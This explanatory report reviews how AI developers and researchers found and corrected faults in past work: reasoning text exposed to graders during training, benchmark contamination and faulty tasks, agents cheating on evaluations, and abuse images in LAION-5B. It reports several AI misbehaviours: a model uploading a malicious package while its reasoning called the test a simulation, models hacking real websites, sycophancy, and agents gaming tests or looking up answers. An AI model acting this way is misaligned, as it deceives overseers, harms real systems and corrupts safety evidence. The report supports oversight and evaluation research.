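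Anthropic's April report describes no new tests of Opus 4.6 or Sonnet 4.6. It covers the two models in a single sentence, though Anthropic removed some of the surrounding text to protect its intellectual property. Anthropic could argue that if the risk from its most capable model is very low, the risk from weaker ones must be too. But the report leaves out risks from use outside the company because Mythos Preview was not generally available. Its conclusion therefore does not fully cover Opus 4.6, which was generally available.

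### Whether the exposure had any effect

Readers of *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT*, a Redwood Research post copied to an online forum, disagreed about whether the error had any effect. (CoT stands for chain of thought, or reasoning text.) One commenter argued that in tasks like office work, the score depends on whether the model finished the job, so its reasoning should make no difference and exposing the text was sloppy but harmless. Another replied that developers often have the scoring system assess good conduct as well as success, and that even a system that scores only success might penalize a stated plan to cheat.

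Anthropic's account gives the second commenter some support. Anthropic says the reasoning text in some cases reached preference models, AI systems that judge how good an answer is. A preference model might be influenced by the reasoning, while a program that only checks whether a spreadsheet has the right total would ignore it.

Redwood Research thought the error significantly reduced confidence in the reasoning text but posed little immediate danger, because the affected models were not very dangerous. Redwood also noted that Anthropic relied little on this text in its case for safety, and Redwood did not consider the error typical of the company's safety work. It was more worried about the process. It estimated that noticing the problem in Opus 4.6 or Sonnet 4.6 should have taken someone a few hours, and that building a system to catch most such errors before training would have taken a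 couple of weeks. Anthropic had also exposed the reasoning text of an earlier model, Claude Opus 4, apparently because it had not decided whether avoiding this was a priority.

Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood suspects that Anthropic's models reveal less of their reasoning than OpenAI's do, but he doesn't think these errors are the main cause. Claude models sometimes reason in the answer itself, which the scoring system is supposed to read, and what they learn there may spread to the reasoning text. If he is right, removing the errors would restore only part of what the reasoning text could reveal.

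The error also outlasted the April report. It affected 7.8% of episodes for Claude Opus 4.7. According to a summary by the brokerage Webull, Anthropic's August 2026 risk report estimates that scoring had access to reasoning text in at least 2.7% of episodes for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. New controls are meant to bring that figure below 0.1%. Some of this training may have happened before Anthropic found the error, so the figures do not necessarily mean that the repair failed.

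An incident with Mythos 5 shows why it matters whether reasoning text is reliable. During a cybersecurity test, the model went to great lengths to upload a malicious package to PyPI, the public library from which programmers install most Python software. Its reasoning text repeatedly described the situation as a simulation. Anthropic found clear evidence in the test environment that the internet was real, and judged that the model's actions were consistent with knowing this. Someone who trusted the reasoning text would instead conclude that the model had made an honest mistake.

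Anthropic edited the record of the incident to make it clearer that the incident was not a simulation, then had the model continue from there. The model still took offensive actions, even though it acknowledged a greater chance of real harm. The experiment tests the model's behavior under different conditions, so it is useful even if the reasoning text is unreliable. Anthropic also published the record of the incident so that other researchers could examine it.

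### OpenAI's search of past training runs

OpenAI found its error by building a system to detect when scoring had used reasoning text, then running it on past training runs. The system, which can also prevent future errors, identified which released models had been affected. In some of their training runs, AI graders had been able to read the models' reasoning text.

OpenAI investigated whether the error had made the models' reasoning text less useful for monitoring and concluded that a substantial effect was unlikely. Before publishing, it sent a draft to Redwood Research, which responded with *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"* (RL is reinforcement learning). The reviewer mostly agreed with OpenAI, based on three kinds of evidence.

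In the most direct check, OpenAI measured how often a grader that saw the reasoning text agreed with one that did not. These graders agreed about as often as two graders that both lacked the text but had slightly different instructions. So access to the reasoning text did not have a large effect on the scores.

OpenAI also looked at a "monitorability score", which measures how well a monitor can work out what a model is doing from its reasoning text. The score stayed fairly constant through the affected parts of training. OpenAI repeated the training for one model, GPT-5.4 Instant, and got a similar score, which is the closest thing to a controlled experiment in either company's re-review. It did not repeat the training for GPT-5.4 Thinking, which is designed to reason at length before answering and so gives a monitor more to read.

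OpenAI deliberately let graders read reasoning text in experiments to see how much of this training would change what models wrote. The amounts it tried did not noticeably change the properties it measured. All but one of the experiments exposed more samples to graders than the error had in any released model.

The reviewer estimated that this evidence removed 80% of the extra concern the error had raised about deploying the affected models. For example, if learning of the error had raised someone's estimate of a risk from 1% to 2%, the evidence would bring it down to 1.2%. The 80% is a personal judgment. It is high because the most obvious worry was that the effect might be huge, and a huge effect would have shown up in OpenAI's measurements.

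Some smaller effects would have gone unnoticed. The reviewer imagines a model that has a harmful goal and mentions it in 0.1% of the affected attempts. Graders would mark those attempts down, and the model would learn to stop mentioning the goal. The affected grader scored 1.5% of the attempts in GPT-5.4 Thinking's training, so this would involve only about 15 attempts per million. The graders' average scores would barely change, and the monitorability score might not change at all. OpenAI staff told the reviewer that they considered this unlikely but could not share their reasons.

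The reviewer estimated about a 3% chance that the error had suppressed mentions of harmful goals or done something similarly worrying. Even then, the model's reasoning text would probably reveal an attempt to do serious damage, because the model would have learned only to stop mentioning its goals. The greater problem would be that researchers might have missed evidence that something was wrong with the model. Later models could also pick up the same habit by training on its outputs.

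### Effects too small to measure

A test that finds no effect rules out only effects it could have detected. In the grader comparison, two graders with slightly different instructions might disagree 3% of the time even if neither sees the reasoning text. In that case, the comparison could not rule out that seeing the text had changed 1% of the scores.

One percent of the 1.5% of attempts that the grader scored is 1.5 in every 10,000. The reviewer guessed that the whole training run might have involved ten trillion tokens, the short pieces of text that a model processes, in which case even this small share of changed scores would cover about 1.5 billion tokens. Redwood Research thinks this could be more training than almost any study used to examine how quickly models stop revealing things in their reasoning. OpenAI knows the true amount but treats it as commercially sensitive.

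To show that an error had no important effect, a developer needs to know how large an effect its tests could have missed and how small an effect would still matter. OpenAI knew roughly how large an effect it could have missed, and it ran experiments to try to find out how small an effect would matter. The reviewer found the experiments compelling for the properties they covered, such as how confident the reasoning sounds. But a model might learn to stop mentioning a harmful goal after much less training than it takes to change its general tone. The reviewer suggested repeating the experiments with properties like whether the reasoning mentions a harmful goal.

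Statements that a company found no evidence of harm have the same limitation. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes another lapse from the August report. From May 2025 to April 2026, Anthropic's filters for biological risks did not run on its models' conversations with the contractors who rate their answers. About 50,000 people had this unfiltered access. A setting meant for internal use had switched off the blocking and the logging, so anyone looking for misuse afterward had to go back to the raw conversations.

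Webull reports that Anthropic fixed the problem and found no evidence of misuse. How reassuring this is depends on how many of the 133 million exchanges Anthropic examined and how it searched them.

### What outsiders could and could not find

In its post on Anthropic's errors, Redwood Research had praised OpenAI for apparently keeping its models' reasoning text out of training. It noted that OpenAI's models seemed quite willing to describe their intentions to misbehave, and it had heard that staff were working hard to preserve this. Redwood had to judge from published examples and what people told it, neither of which would reveal a small error in the training code. OpenAI found the error because it could search the training runs.

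Even outside reviewers with private information can miss an error if that information comes from a developer who hasn't found the error. METR (2026), a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, reviewed Anthropic's February report on Opus 4.6 using evidence from Anthropic that was not in the public version, but Anthropic didn't disclose the larger error in Opus 4.6 until April. To find such an error independently, a reviewer would probably need access to the training code or records, which usually means working inside the company.

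Outside reviewers are more useful for testing a developer's conclusions after the developer has found an error. Redwood's reviewer struggled to assess some of OpenAI's main claims because the draft left out crucial information. OpenAI answered the most important questions in the published version.

The reviewer then considered how convincing the evidence was at three levels of trust:

| Assumption about what OpenAI did not publish | How the evidence looks |
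|---|---|
| It supports OpenAI's conclusions | Very reasonable |
| It counts for nothing either way | A bit worse, because OpenAI made several claims without sharing the evidence |
| OpenAI left out whatever would hurt its case | Not convincing |

The 80% estimate is closest to the middle row. A regulator that has to approve models from all developers, including less candid ones, might reasonably apply the strictest standard, which OpenAI's re-review would not have met. Similarly, in the Synapse Labs case, the European Medicines Agency refused to let companies save their approvals by further analysing unreliable data.

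Still, both AI companies disclosed errors that outsiders would probably not have discovered. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, credits Anthropic with voluntarily revealing many things in August, some of them alarming. If disclosure leads only to criticism or suspension, developers will have less reason to look for old errors. Harsh penalties for self-reported errors could therefore make approved models less safe.

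A series of failures at OpenAI prompted Anthropic to do a large review of its own past tests. The review found that models in one test had unintended access to the open internet 141,006 times, and that they hacked real websites in three incidents. thezvi points out that Anthropic noticed none of this when it ran the test, which casts some doubt on its claim that its monitoring would catch a badly misbehaving model.

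### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

Users can sometimes find a missed defect faster than the developer or a professional reviewer. On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. The new version flattered people, endorsed their doubts and anger, and encouraged impulsive decisions. Complaints spread quickly. OpenAI changed the model's instructions on 27 April to reduce the problem and began restoring the previous version the next day.

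The update had passed OpenAI's checks. It did well on the standard tests, and a small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt its behavior was slightly off, but OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy, the tendency to tell people what they want to hear. The company trusted the favorable results over the testers' impressions, and later called this the wrong decision.

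The trial with users may have failed for the same reason as the training. OpenAI had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which it believed had weakened the training signal that limited sycophancy. People often like answers that agree with them, so a trial that measures whether users like the model will tend to favor a model with the same fault that the reward encouraged.

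OpenAI then changed how it approves releases. It said it would add tests for sycophancy, give more weight to hands-on testing, and let some users try new versions earlier and comment on them. It also said it would treat behavioral problems, such as deception or an unsuitable personality, as reasons to block a release even when other metrics looked good.

These changes apply to later versions. The version of GPT-4o that OpenAI restored had also been approved without a release test for sycophancy. In its two public explanations, from 29 April and 2 May, OpenAI did not mention re-testing that version or any earlier one. It could rely on the restored version's record of use, since that version had not caused a similar outcry. But mild sycophancy could easily go unreported, because the people it affects may enjoy it.

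When OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, it published test results in which the main GPT-5 model scored about a third as high for sycophancy as the most recent version of GPT-4o. So OpenAI eventually tested an older model for this fault, but as a baseline for its successor. Developers could learn much more about their approved models, at little extra cost, by running each new release test on every model still in use and publishing the results as soon as they have them.

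## Faulty and contaminated tests: which past scores can be corrected

If a test has a wrong answer key, anyone who kept a model's old answers can mark them again and publish a corrected score. Contamination, the presence of test questions or answers in a model's training data, is harder to correct for. Fixing the test doesn't remove what the model learned from that data, so researchers can at best estimate how much the contamination raised the score.

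### GPT-3's clean and dirty questions

OpenAI made such an estimate in 2020, after it found the bug in GPT-3's filter. The filter looked for runs of 13 words that appeared in both a test and the training text, and cut them out along with some of the surrounding text. Because of the bug, it failed on long documents such as books.

OpenAI searched the training text again instead of retraining the model. It labeled a test question "dirty" if it shared a run of words with any training document, and "clean" otherwise. For most tests the run was 8 to 13 words long, depending on the length of the questions. OpenAI then compared the model's score on each test's clean questions with its score on the whole test. A model that had memorized answers should do worse on the clean questions.

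In about a quarter of the tests, more than half of the questions were potentially contaminated, but most scores hardly changed. The table shows four of the harder cases.

| Test | Questions | Clean questions | Score on all | Score on clean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PIQA (everyday physical reasoning) | 1,838 | 1,312 | 82.3 | 79.3 |
| Winograd (working out what a pronoun refers to) | 273 | 109 | 88.6 | 86.2 |
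| DROP (reading and arithmetic) | 9,536 | 638 | 36.5 | 29.5 |
| QuAC (questions about a passage) | 7,353 | 38 | 44.3 | 54.1 |

PIQA's score fell three points on the clean questions. The model may have memorized some of the other questions, or the clean ones may just be harder. OpenAI suspected they were harder, because a model 25 times smaller, which could memorize much less, showed a similar drop. It couldn't prove this, so it marked the score with an asterisk. It also marked the Winograd score, because it found 132 of the test's puzzles in the training text in a different format. Winograd's score fell 2.4 points, but with only 109 clean questions, chance alone could easily produce a drop that size.

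DROP's larger fall is probably misleading. Every matching document contained the passage, which the test gives the model anyway, but not the questions or answers. QuAC had too few clean questions for a useful comparison. For five other tests, nearly all the material was in the training text, so OpenAI couldn't make even a rough estimate and left the results out.

The method depends on what counts as an overlap. In *Evaluation data contamination in LLMs*, Singh, Kocyigit and colleagues (2024) compared four definitions on 13 tests and seven models, and judged each definition by whether the models did better on the questions it flagged. With a definition modeled on OpenAI's, they found a significant gain for 36 combinations of model and test. With one that counted only the longest shared passage, they found a significant gain for 54, and it was the only definition that revealed any gain on two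 mathematics tests and one programming test.

For the largest model, a version of Meta's Llama 1, Singh and colleagues estimated gains from contamination of 18% on HumanEval, a set of programming problems, and 25% on Big Bench Hard, a set of reasoning tasks. They concluded that many developers had underestimated the effect of contamination. But they also made their estimates by comparing clean questions with the whole test, so they can't rule out that the clean questions were harder.

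### SWE-bench and its replacements

SWE-bench, released in 2023, had faulty graders as well as contamination. Each task gives a model a description of a real fault in one of 12 open-source Python projects, along with the code from before the repair. The model writes a fix, and hidden tests grade it. The project's developers wrote those tests to check their own solution, so the tests often reject other correct solutions. To pass one task, the fix had to issue a warning in the exact words the developers had agreed on in a discussion the model never saw.

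To make SWE-bench Verified, the cleaned version of SWE-bench, OpenAI had 93 software developers screen 1,699 tasks, three to a task. It dropped a task if any reviewer reported a serious problem, which removed 68.3% of them, and released 500 of the rest in August 2024. GPT-4o's best score rose from 16% on the original benchmark to 33.2% on the cleaned version.

The February 2026 audit of the cleaned version covered only the 138 tasks that OpenAI's model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers examined each task. OpenAI found 59.4% of these tasks faulty, which is about 82 tasks, or 16% of the full set of 500. The true share could be higher because the audit left out the other 362. In 35.5% of the audited tasks, the tests required details, such as a function name, that the task description didn't mention. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for features that weren't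 in the description.

Suppose a model solved 400 of the 500 tasks, for a score of 80%. If it failed all 82 faulty tasks, dropping them raises its score to 400 out of 418, or 96%. But if 31 of its successes were on faulty tasks, the corrected score is 369 out of 418, or 88%.

Models sometimes solve faulty tasks, which can be a sign of contamination. OpenAI found that GPT-5.2 had solved 31 tasks that the company considered almost impossible. In one of them, the hidden tests required an option called "edit_only", which the description did not clearly ask for. GPT-5.2's reasoning text mentioned the option and roughly which version of the software had introduced it. Dropping the faulty tasks would remove this success from the score, but it would leave in any successes on sound tasks that came from remembered answers.

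To look for contamination more widely, OpenAI had GPT-5 question three models about every task for up to 15 turns, changing its approach as it went. All three could reproduce the original fix or the exact wording of the description for some tasks. Gemini 3 Flash did so when given only a task's identification number. GPT-5 had been given the answers and could have revealed them, so a second model checked the strongest cases for leaks. The experiment shows that the models' training data included some of the tasks, but it doesn't measure how much this raised their scores. OpenAI stopped reporting scores on the test and advised other developers to stop too.

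Whether someone can correct an old score depends on the fault and on what they kept:

| Fault | What a correction requires |
|---|---|
| Wrong answer key, or tests that are too strict or too lenient | The model's saved answers and a corrected grader |
| A description that omits a requirement | A new run with a better description, or a new total without the task |
| Cheating during the test | Saved transcripts to find it, and ideally a new run without the loophole |
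| Poor tools for the model to work with | A new run with better tools |
| Test material in the training data | No exact correction; only an estimate, or a score on new questions |

OpenAI recommended that developers switch to SWE-Bench Pro, which has longer tasks and showed fewer signs of contamination. It withdrew the recommendation in July 2026, after an audit in which it estimated that about 30% of the public tasks were broken. An automated filter first flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks as suspicious. AI agents investigated these and a researcher made the final decisions, counting 200 as broken, or 27.4% of the public tasks. Five software engineers also reviewed each flagged task and counted 249 as broken, or 34.1%. OpenAI based its estimate on these two counts.

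The best models had scored 80.3%, or about 587 of the 731 tasks. If 200 tasks are broken, only 531 are sound, so at least 56 of those successes were on broken tasks. The engineers counted more broken tasks, which raises that minimum to 105. Tests that checked too little explain some of these successes. This was the fault the engineers chose most often for about 69 tasks (9.4%). In other cases a model may have guessed the hidden requirement or found the answer.

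Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks AI models, had already dropped SWE-Bench Pro from its coding index in June. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that some models had copied the solution from a project's history of changes instead of working it out. After the company switched to a different test, OpenAI's coding agent Codex, running GPT-5.5, rose from 65 points to 76 and overtook Anthropic's Claude Code running Opus 4.8, at 73. Codex had scored only 31 on SWE-Bench Pro, so OpenAI stood to gain from the test's decline. The new ranking may well be more accurate, but it comes from replacing the test, and the old SWE-Bench Pro scores are still uncorrected.

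### GPT-4o's risk rating

A test score can stay on record after its test is replaced if a developer has used it to rate a model's risk. OpenAI published its safety report on GPT-4o, the *GPT-4o System Card* (2024), on 8 August 2024, five days before it announced SWE-bench Verified. The card rates the model's autonomy risk as Low and gives a SWE-bench score of 19% as part of the evidence. Within a week, the company had reported a score of 33.2% for the same model. The card still gives the Low rating and the 19% score.

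The faulty test may not have caused the lower figure. The web version of OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card* calls the test "SWE-Bench", but the PDF version reports the same 19% as a result on 477 tasks from SWE-bench Verified. If the PDF is right, OpenAI had already used cleaned tasks, and the higher score probably came from better software around the model.

When OpenAI released the cleaned test, it noted that GPT-4's score on a smaller version of SWE-bench ranged from 2.7% to 28.3%, depending on the software that fed it the code and ran its commands. To detect an underestimate caused by poor software, evaluators have to run the model on the tasks again with better tools, rather than re-mark its old answers.

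Other results also supported the Low rating. GPT-4o failed all 100 attempts at end-to-end tasks testing whether it could copy itself and acquire resources, and all ten attempts at a set of machine-learning tasks from METR. Even a Medium rating for autonomy would not have stopped the release, since OpenAI allowed itself to deploy models rated Medium or below. GPT-4o's overall rating was already Medium because of its ability to persuade people.

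OpenAI had good reasons to leave the rating alone, but someone who reads the card today can't tell whether the company ever reconsidered it. A dated note with the new score and a sentence on why the rating still stood would have been enough. In its audit of SWE-Bench Pro, OpenAI acknowledged that flawed tests can misrepresent the case for a model's safety. In the announcement, it withdrew a recommendation about which test to use but didn't mention revising any model's risk rating.

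### Searching old transcripts for cheating

Many tests now let a model run commands and use the internet, which gives it more ways to pass without doing the intended task. The record of each run, or transcript, usually shows how it passed. In late 2025 the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) went back through transcripts from its own past tests. Hamin and Edelman, in *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations*, give the share of runs in which a model succeeded by cheating:

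- 0.3% on Cybench, a set of challenges from past hacking competitions. GPT-5 and o3 searched the internet for published solutions.
- About 0.3% on SWE-bench Verified. In some runs o3 looked up a newer version of the code that already contained the fix, and in others o4-mini found ways to satisfy the tests without repairing the fault.
- 4.8% on CAISI's private version of CVE-Bench, which asks a model to exploit a particular security hole. Several models crashed the server by other means, for instance by flooding it with random data.

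To find these cases, CAISI gave several language models each transcript, along with the intended solution and the original score. Each model rated from 1 to 10 how confident it was that cheating had occurred, and CAISI reported cases with an average rating of at least 5. People then checked every successful case it reported. The true rates could be higher, because this method may have missed some cases, and several models can easily miss the same ones.

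An effect that is small on average can be larger for one model. According to CAISI, o4-mini was the only model that passed SWE-bench Verified tasks by gaming the tests. It did so on five of 498 tasks, which raised its score by one percentage point. One point can matter in a close ranking, but the faulty tasks had a much larger effect.

Once evaluators find that a model cheated, they still have to decide how to correct its score. Suppose a model passes 50 of 100 tasks, five of them by cheating. Counting those five as failures gives 45%. Leaving them out gives 45 out of 95, or 47%. Neither figure shows whether the model could have solved the five tasks honestly. This matters most in tests for dangerous abilities, where counting a shortcut as a failure could make a capable model look safer than it is. Rerunning the five tasks without the shortcut would show whether the model can solve them.

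CAISI's *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating* suggests finding and discarding the affected runs when cheating is rare, and adding a check for it to the scoring when it is common. CAISI has since rewritten some of its instructions and now runs its coding tests without internet access. Rerunning a test under stricter rules can also show how much the old rules raised scores. CAISI cites an experiment by Scale AI, a company that tests models, in which blocking a site that hosts many benchmarks lowered performance by about 15%.

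Saved transcripts also let outsiders check past scores. SWE-bench's leaderboard stores records of the runs developers submit. When users discovered that models could look up future fixes in a project's history, they went back through those records to see how much this had affected the rankings. Outsiders can't check this if a developer publishes only a final percentage.

Transcripts can also reveal scores that are too low. A model that refuses a dangerous task, or can't open a file, may look less capable than it is. The UK AI Security Institute's *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts* describes a search of 6,390 transcripts for problems such as refusals and faulty tools.

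The problem may be growing. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* gives the institute's 2026 cheating rates on cybersecurity tests, which range from 7.8% for Claude Mythos Preview to 14.1% for GPT-5.4. These rates appear to include failed attempts, so they are not directly comparable with CAISI's. CAISI found that failed attempts were much more common than successful ones.

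### Whether models forget test questions

If a model looked up an answer during a test, rerunning the test offline can correct its score. Rerunning doesn't help if the model learned the answer in training, unless it has since forgotten it.

Models can forget test questions they were trained on. In *How much can we forget about Data Contamination?*, Bordt, Srinivas and colleagues (2024) trained small models on text in which they had planted test questions between 4 and 144 times. They measured the amount of training against the Chinchilla guideline, a common standard of about 20 tokens of text for each of a model's parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). After twice the guideline amount of training, a model with 124 million parameters scored 18 points higher on questions planted 12 times than on questions left out of its training text. After 15 times the guideline amount, it had no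 measurable advantage.

In another experiment, Bordt and colleagues planted all the test questions early in training and then continued training on fresh text. After five times the guideline amount of fresh text, even questions that had appeared 144 times gave the model no advantage. The researchers also showed a partly trained model with about a billion parameters the questions from four tests, four times each, which raised its scores by an average of 15 points. The first 1% of the remaining training removed 96% of that gain.

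Part of the explanation is a standard technique called weight decay, which shrinks all of a model's parameters slightly at every training step. If λ is the learning rate, which sets the size of each step, and γ is the strength of the decay, each step multiplies the existing parameters by 1 − λγ. After T steps, what remains of an earlier change is roughly

e^(−γλT)

With a weight decay of 0.1 and an average learning rate of 0.0003, a change to a model's weights shrinks to 5% of its original size after about 100,000 steps. Large training runs can last several times as long. In the experiments, forgetting was even faster.

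The calculation assumes that later training doesn't teach the same thing again. Bordt and colleagues found that a model didn't completely forget the test questions if it kept training on the same text, and that questions spread evenly through training had the strongest lasting effect. Larger models also gained more from contamination when trained on the same amount of text. The study only covered models with up to 1.6 billion parameters, so the results may not apply to much larger ones.

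Older models had less opportunity to forget. GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters but trained on only 300 billion tokens, less than a tenth of the guideline, so forgetting probably doesn't explain why most of its scores barely changed on clean questions. More likely, many of the overlaps gave away no answers, or OpenAI's method missed some of the effect. The largest Llama 1 model trained on roughly the guideline amount, which fits the large gains Singh and colleagues estimated for it.

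### Reworded questions

Later evidence suggests that training often does keep exposing models to the same material. In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) searched the published training data of the model Olmo 3 for passages that meant the same as a test question, even if they shared few words with it. A filter that matches runs of words would miss most of these passages.

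They converted each text into a list of numbers representing its meaning, found the passages closest to each question, and had a language model judge whether they were duplicates. They found at least one match for every question in MBPP, a set of simple programming exercises, and for 77.5% of those in CodeForces, a set of harder ones. At least half of the logic puzzles in the ZebraLogic test were in the data word for word. MuSR, a set of murder mysteries, had no duplicates.

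These figures probably understate the problem, because the search covered only 1% of the text from the main stage of training. It covered all the data from the later stages, which a model has little time left to forget, and found duplicates of programming questions there too.

MuSR was useful for experiments because it was absent from the data. Spiesberger and colleagues gave Olmo 3 extra training on copies of half of the mysteries, with worked solutions written by a stronger model. Its score rose from 66.0% to 87.9% on the mysteries it had seen and to 87.3% on the ones it hadn't. Reworded copies raised scores about as much as exact ones. The model hardly improved on a different test of detective puzzles, so it seems to have become better at MuSR but not at solving detective puzzles in general.

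This is a serious problem for the method that OpenAI used for GPT-3. Both halves of the mysteries had risen by more than 20 points, but someone who compared the clean half with the whole test would find a difference of about 0.3 points and conclude that contamination had hardly mattered. Comparing clean and dirty questions works only if practice on one question doesn't help with the others.

The result doesn't hold for every test. Training on exact copies of ZebraLogic questions raised the score, but training on reworded copies mostly didn't. With MBPP, training on reworded copies also raised the model's score from 55.3% to 67.0% on a different programming test, which looks more like real learning.

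The extra training in these experiments was also much more concentrated than anything a developer would do by accident. Spiesberger and colleagues therefore ran a milder version, in which reworded mysteries made up 500 of 10,000 training examples. The model scored 66.4% on the mysteries it had seen in reworded form and 54.4% on the rest, compared with 50.0% for a model trained only on clean examples. Qwen3, a different model, showed a similar gain on the seen mysteries but none on the others. There is therefore fairly strong evidence that reworded copies help with the same questions, but mixed evidence that realistic amounts of them help with other questions.

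Even 5% may be too high for many tests. The researchers based that figure on how often they had found duplicates of MBPP, whose simple exercises have equivalents all over the internet. A test with long and unusual questions, like MuSR itself, would probably have far fewer duplicates.

The two lines of research conflict less than they seem to. A few copies of test material early in a long training run probably have little lasting effect on scores, but material that is repeated in different words or appears near the end can still raise them. SWE-bench is probably closer to the second case, because its tasks come from popular projects whose code and release notes are widely available online. OpenAI's questioning showed that recent models had still memorized some of the fixes, however long their training had been.

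Spiesberger and colleagues warn against dismissing progress on benchmarks as an illusion. They argue that recent gains reflect both better models and more test-like training data. For one old score, though, it is usually impossible to say how much each contributed, because most developers don't publish their training data and outsiders can't repeat the search.

The best alternative is to test the old model on new, unpublished questions of the same kind. This can't correct the published score, but it shows whether the score overstated the model's ability, provided someone can still run the model. OpenAI now favors tests that experts write privately, despite the cost.

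## Faulty data filters: what remains in datasets and trained models

LAION, a nonprofit that publishes datasets for AI research, filtered its image collection LAION-5B for illegal content before releasing it. The filters let through links to images of child sexual abuse. LAION later deleted the links it could identify, but this did not change the copies of the dataset that other people had already made, the smaller datasets they had built from it, or the image generators they had trained on it.

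### Cleaning LAION-5B

LAION-5B is a list of more than 5.8 billion links to images on the web, each with a caption. LAION doesn't distribute the images, so anyone training a model on them has to download them. LAION has described its original filters as "rigorous".

In December 2023, however, *Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models* (Thiel, 2023) reported many hundreds of known images of child sexual abuse material (CSAM) in the dataset. Thiel, a researcher at Stanford University, compared digital fingerprints of the images with lists kept by child-protection groups. He also used classifiers and similarity searches to look for images that weren't on any list, and outside organizations confirmed many of those he found.

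LAION withdrew the dataset immediately and published a cleaned version, Re-LAION-5B, in August 2024. According to LAION (2024), two child-protection organizations supplied 16.2 million fingerprints and Thiel supplied 3,114 more. LAION compared these with fingerprints of its own images, which it had computed in early 2023 to stop anyone from swapping the pictures behind its links. This let LAION check the images without opening suspect links, including images that had since disappeared from the web. It found 2,236 matches, about one for every 2.6 million links.

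LAION calls this an upper limit because many of the links no longer work, but it covers only the images that LAION's sources knew about. The two organizations' lists produced at most 1,147 of the matches, so nearly half came from Thiel's much shorter list alone, and a fourth source might have found more. Older models may also have been trained on images whose links were dead by 2024, since those links may still have worked in 2022, when developers were downloading the training images.

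LAION therefore also removed other images on suspicion, dropping any that were automatically scored as almost certainly sexual and had warning words in their captions. This removed about 65 million images, or 1.1% of the dataset, roughly 29,000 for every match. A stricter version of the dataset leaves out most sexual content and loses 176 million images. Unlike a regulator, which could hardly suspend 29,000 medicines to catch one bad one, LAION could remove millions of harmless images and still have a useful dataset.

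### Copies and derived datasets

People who had downloaded the old list could clean it by deleting every link missing from the new one. Comparing the lists doesn't reveal which links are illegal, because the missing links include tens of millions of others. But LAION could only urge people to clean their copies. Stanford Internet Observatory's *Investigation Finds AI Image Generation Models Trained on Child Abuse* points out that cleaning an open dataset, or stopping its distribution, is hard when no central authority hosts the data.

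Some derived datasets need more attention than others. *Mitigating Downstream Model Risks via Model Provenance* (2024) traces a medical image model called PLIP back to LAION-5B. PLIP's developers used about 32,000 of the dataset's images without rigorously filtering them for abuse. A random sample of that size would have about a 1.2% chance of including any of the 2,236 matches, and the chance is probably lower for images selected for medical use. A model trained on a billion of the images would almost certainly have had at least one match in its training data.

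Copies of a dataset can stay in use after the original is withdrawn, as happened with two face and person recognition datasets. Microsoft's MS-Celeb-1M and DukeMTMC, which contains video of people on Duke University's campus, both disappeared from their official websites in April 2019 after critics objected to how the images were gathered and used. In *Mitigating Dataset Harms Requires Stewardship*, Peng, Mathur and Narayanan examined 946 papers that cited these two datasets, Labeled Faces in the Wild, or their derivatives. The table gives their 2021 findings for the two withdrawn datasets.

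| | MS-Celeb-1M | DukeMTMC |
|---|---|---|
| Original dataset | Still available from two archives | No copy found |
| Derived datasets still offering original images | 5 | 2 |
| Public code repositories still offering models trained on it | 20 | None found |
| Sampled papers from 2020 that used the dataset or a derivative | 54 | 73 |

The sample covered about a fifth of the relevant papers, so the full totals for 2020 may have been around 270 and 365. Peng and colleagues consider their counts lower bounds because they knew of no systematic way to find every derivative. The counts cover only published research and stop less than two years after the withdrawals, so use may have declined later.

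DukeMTMC was withdrawn more successfully than MS-Celeb-1M, in that nobody could find the original any more, but researchers used DukeMTMC and its derivatives more often than MS-Celeb-1M. Most used derivatives, one of which, a set of cropped images for recognizing the same person on different cameras, had become much more popular than the original.

Some researchers may not have known that anything was wrong. Microsoft told a reporter that it had removed MS-Celeb-1M because "the research challenge is over". One of DukeMTMC's creators apologized for breaking the university's rules on research with human subjects, but the apology did not appear in official channels. Afterward, the MS-Celeb-1M site showed filler text and the DukeMTMC site showed an error message. A notice explaining the problem would have given journals and conferences a reason to question papers that used the datasets, although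 it wouldn't have deleted any copies.

The withdrawals also removed the official copies of the licenses. Microsoft's license had allowed only non-commercial research and prohibited redistribution of the data. Peng and colleagues found 21 repositories with models trained on MS-Celeb-1M, and 18 of them offered the models under licenses that permit commercial use. Someone who downloads such a model gets much of the benefit of the data without seeing the original conditions.

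### Why nobody can recall Stable Diffusion 1.5

In 2022, the company Runway released Stable Diffusion 1.5, an image generator trained on images from LAION-5B. Runway published the model's weights, so it cannot recall the copies that people have downloaded. The same is true of Meta and Llama 2.

The model remained on Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, for more than eight months after Thiel's report. IEEE Spectrum's *Was an AI Image Generator Taken Down for Making Child Porn?* (2024), an opinion article by campaigners who had pressed for its removal, reports over 6 million downloads in the last month. One user can download a model many times, so this is not a count of people. Runway took the model down on 29 August 2024, the day before LAION announced the cleaned dataset. As with MS-Celeb-1M, the official reason was unrelated to the fault. ABC News' *Child abuse images removed from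 AI image-generator training source, researchers say* reports that Runway called the removal a "planned deprecation" of models and code that nobody was actively maintaining.

Other copies stayed online. The campaigners found Stable Diffusion 1.5 and hundreds of its derivatives on Civitai, another sharing site, which told them it would remove the model only if there was evidence of misuse. *Deepfakes on Demand* (Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt, 2025) reported more than 3 million monthly downloads of the model on Hugging Face itself. The paper doesn't date this count but cites other figures from January 2025, so somebody had probably uploaded the model again.

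Removing the derivatives has been just as difficult. In May 2025 Civitai banned models designed to imitate real people. Users responded by saving more than 5,000 of these models and uploading them to Hugging Face, where some stayed up for nearly five months despite repeated requests to remove them (Kamachee, Casper and colleagues, 2025, *Video Deepfake Abuse*).

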